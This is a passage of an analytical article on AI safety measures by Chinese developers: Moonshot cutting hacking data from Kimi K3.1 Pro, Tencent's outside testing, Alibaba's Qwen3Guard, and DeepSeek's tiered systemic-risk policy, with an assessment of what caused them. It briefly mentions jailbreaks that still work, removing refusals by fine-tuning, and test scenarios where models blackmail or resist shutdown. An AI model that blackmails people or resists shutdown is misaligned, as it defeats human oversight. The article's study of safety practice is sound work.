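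DeepSeek released both updates before it published its risk policy, so the published policy can't have caused the improvement. It may instead describe work the company had already begun.

### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

Moonshot made the clearest change to a model's weights. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

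The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the increase (9.5 of 57.5 points). K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and an attacker who fails on one task in five instead of one in ten is not much worse off. But removing knowledge is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A user can remove a refusal by training the model on a few examples of compliant answers, whereas restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and teaching it to the model. The removal also made Moonshot's model less useful to the many customers who want to find flaws in their own software.

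Stan reports that in November 2026 Tencent worked with two outside safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. Unlike Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, these tests came early enough for the developer to fix a problem or hold the model back. Stan gives no results for Hy4, so it is unclear whether the tests led Tencent to change anything.

Alibaba's best-known measure is Qwen3Guard, a family of downloadable models released in September 2025 that check prompts and answers for harmful content. An American company hosting any chatbot can run one alongside it. This partly solves the problem that DeepSeek's guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and so don't cover copies of its models hosted elsewhere.

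Alibaba has also withheld the weights of some of its strongest models. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). It continued to publish the weights of smaller models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. Withholding the weights gives Alibaba more control over misuse, but it also lets the company charge everyone who uses the model, so the decision is poor evidence of concern about safety.

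### How DeepSeek's risk policy works

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks three questions about a model: what it can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 explains that the second question is separate because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is a different case from one that does.

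DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model in that risk area and with the leading models available only through a controlled service. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in the risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
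| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still be L3 in biology.

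A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The risk that remains after all safeguards on an L3 model must be clearly below the red line, and DeepSeek has to record the reasons for its estimate. According to 智东西, the estimate for each harm covers its severity and likelihood, how uncertain both are and why, how much the model adds to the existing risk, and how much risk accumulates in total.

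DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to release the weights, so it could offer a model in its app without ever letting anyone download it. Before releasing any weights, it has to test the model in all four areas without the service's guardrails. For L2 models, it also has to prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网.

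The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* adds that the people who evaluate a model's safety must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

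DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model and its limits, with each new general-purpose model. In the card, it must confirm that it carried out the assessment, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain why it released the model. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, outsiders will no longer have to guess whether it tested a model.

DeepSeek has promised to monitor public reports and research about its models after their release, and to accept feedback through a published contact. The contact would give a tester like FAR.AI a recognised way to report an old jailbreak, but DeepSeek has not promised to fix the problems it learns about.

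### What the policy leaves open

The tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. In a hypothetical case, a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a biology test, the best open-weight model scores 55 and the frontier is at 80. DeepSeek's model is L2, so the ethics committee has to approve its release. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

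This is partly reasonable, because a slightly weaker model adds little risk if a criminal can already download a more dangerous one. But if several developers follow the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to justify, even when no developer would have wanted to go that far alone. DeepSeek could catch this problem if it takes the estimate of cumulative risk seriously.

The current flagship, August's V4 Pro, would probably have passed easily. Concordia AI found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. If DeepSeek agreed, the model would be L1 in every area, and the company could publish the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. At present the strictest parts of the policy place little burden on DeepSeek because Moonshot and others have more capable models, but that will change if DeepSeek takes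 the lead.

A weakness to jailbreaks would not alone put a model in a higher tier. The tiers are based mainly on ability, which is reasonable for open weights, since anyone can remove the refusals. But below L2, DeepSeek decides how bad a model's results without guardrails must be to stop its release.

The policy generally relies on expert judgement. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that it has no fixed numerical limits and that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for its most capable models. Without fixed limits, nobody outside the company can tell whether an L3 model had a comfortable margin or hardly any. 智东西 also asks how DeepSeek will measure the margin. Fixed limits have drawbacks too, because a test can become outdated or turn out to measure the wrong thing.

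Most of the committee's members are company insiders, and some work on the products whose release it can stop. Liu doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This doubt also applies outside China, since several American companies had already weakened such promises.

### Six possible causes

Six explanations for these changes are plausible, and each leads us to expect something different.

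| Possible cause | When changes should come | How developers should describe them | What they should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western criticism | Within months of a finding | By citing the finding or the tester | Fixes for the reported weaknesses, including in the weights |
| Chinese regulation | After new rules or guidance | In Chinese legal and official terms | Ethics review and controls on content |
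| European law | Around August 2025, when the duties began, or August 2026, when enforcement did | In the terms of the AI Act | Risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Diplomacy | After the summits of September and November 2026 | As keeping AI under human control | Ways to tell governments about incidents |
| Growing capability | As models approach dangerous abilities | By referring to what models can now do | Limits in the areas where abilities grow fastest |
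| Imitation of rivals | Soon after a competitor acts | In the competitor's terms | Measures like the competitor's |

#### Timing

The policy came 22 months after the first Western tests of R1, far too late to be a prompt reaction. Other steps followed criticism more closely. DeepSeek recorded some of the public scores in its *Nature* evaluation in April 2025, about three months after Cisco's test, and the August version of V4 Pro came three months after FAR.AI's attacks. But these intervals are weak evidence that DeepSeek was responding to criticism, because a company that regularly updates its models will often release something within three months of a critical report.

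The other possible causes came close together in the second half of 2026. European enforcement began on 2 August, TC260 published its third framework on 14 September, and Trump and Xi met later that month and again in November. 刘 also describes what American competitors did just before DeepSeek published its policy. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January.

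These last events came too late to have prompted DeepSeek's work. Concordia AI published its commissioned assessment on 25 November and must have started it well before then. The American announcements may have affected when DeepSeek published the policy, but a company is unlikely to form a committee and write a three-tier system in a few days. The November summit is unlikely to have prompted the work for the same reason.

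Publication dates can also mislead about when testing began. If DeepSeek was already evaluating its most serious risks in private, as DIGITIMES relayed, we have to explain both why it began testing and why it began publishing. Fundraising may be part of the explanation, as it is for American companies, because DeepSeek took its first outside money in 2026.

#### Wording

The policy resembles European documents in several places. DeepSeek first says that people usually call these dangers systemic or frontier risks, then uses "systemic risk" throughout, according to 每日经济新闻. It attributes the risk to models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities", the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports. The EU's AI Act also defines systemic risk by reference to "high-impact capabilities".

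The four risk areas are also nearly the same as the EU's. Companies that sign the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice have to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list omits only the radiological and nuclear risks. So close a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since it includes "harmful manipulation", a less obvious choice than weapons or hacking.

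But DeepSeek could easily have picked up European terms through Concordia AI, without worrying about European fines. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also called its report on V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment" and took part in a European AI Office workshop on outside evaluators.

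Chinese regulation also influenced the changes. The name of DeepSeek's committee follows China's 2023 rules on ethics review, which require a committee of at least seven members with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee also has a minimum of seven members, a number that is unlikely to have come from an American safety framework.

None of the accounts of the policy mentioned here reports that it refers to Cisco, CAISI or FAR.AI. DeepSeek does write that a growing body of research suggests advanced models may already be able to cause systemic harm. Much of that research is Western, but it concerns AI in general rather than DeepSeek's poor test results. The first reason DeepSeek gives is the leap in what models can do. A company would naturally prefer that explanation to admitting that its critics were right, so DeepSeek's silence about them is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

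#### Content

The old jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro more than a year after Western testers began publishing jailbreak results. This is the best evidence against a strong direct effect of Western criticism.

The policy addresses some of the critics' other objections better. Testing without guardrails responds to the complaint that a safe app can conceal unsafe weights, and it is close to what Murphy and colleagues recommended in 2025. The promised model card would also fill gaps that Western reviewers had pointed out. For example, Stanford CRFM scored DeepSeek 0 in December 2025 on disclosure of how it acquired its training data, and the card must describe that data. But TC260 had also warned about open weights without safeguards, and European law requires similar documentation, so Western critics can't take sole credit for either change.

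Political content is not one of the four risk areas. Chinese law still requires DeepSeek to censor its public service, but the company evidently deals with that elsewhere. The policy therefore looks more like a response to the official guidance on catastrophic risk, which is voluntary, than to China's binding content rules. A company might follow the guidance anyway because it expects it to become law.

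If European law were the main cause, we would expect DeepSeek to promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office and to give evaluators free access. The accounts of the policy don't mention either promise, or any channel to foreign governments, which would have suggested diplomacy as a cause.

Growing capability explains Moonshot's decision particularly well, because the company cut back hacking, the ability that had grown fastest and was easiest to misuse. But American and British government testers had jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking skills in the summer of 2026, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares to the public, so either of these could also help explain the decision. The Next Web reported that the aim was to limit misuse, which is compatible with all three explanations.

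Capability explains DeepSeek's policy less well. Its models were less capable than Moonshot's, yet *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* presents DeepSeek's policy as the first in China designed for open weights. Imitation may be part of the explanation. DeepSeek adopted the general form of American safety frameworks, with tests for each danger and conditions for release, and adapted it to a company that publishes its weights. Moonshot's and Tencent's measures in October and November may also have made it awkward for DeepSeek to take no public action.

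### The likeliest explanation for each change

The best documented effect of foreign scrutiny came from *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper, in which the referees' comments led DeepSeek to add information about safety. Earlier press coverage may have made the referees more curious about R1's safety, but the press, unlike the referees, had no say in whether the paper was published.

It is harder to say why the models improved in August and October 2026. The tests they did better on include blackmail and shutdown scenarios, which Western researchers had made prominent. Those researchers were mostly studying American models and were not criticising DeepSeek. Their work probably affected Chinese practice more than the jailbreak scores did, because it gave Chinese testers scenarios to use and gave developers examples of a problem to expect in their own models.

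DeepSeek probably adopted the policy because its models were becoming more capable, and Chinese official guidance made it prudent to act. Much of the text seems to have come from European law and Concordia AI's framework. Western criticism of DeepSeek probably helped a little, mostly through its influence on these sources. Without it, the company would probably still have published something similar by 2027, although the policy might have been less specific about testing without guardrails. This judgement is based on a small number of events, several of which happened at almost the same time.

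DeepSeek's next major release will be more informative. Testers can try the V3.2 jailbreak and FAR.AI's two other published attacks on it within a day. If all three still work, the policy will have changed DeepSeek's paperwork more than its models. If they fail on the bare weights, and the model card cites outside research as the reason for the fixes, critics will have the first direct evidence of their influence.
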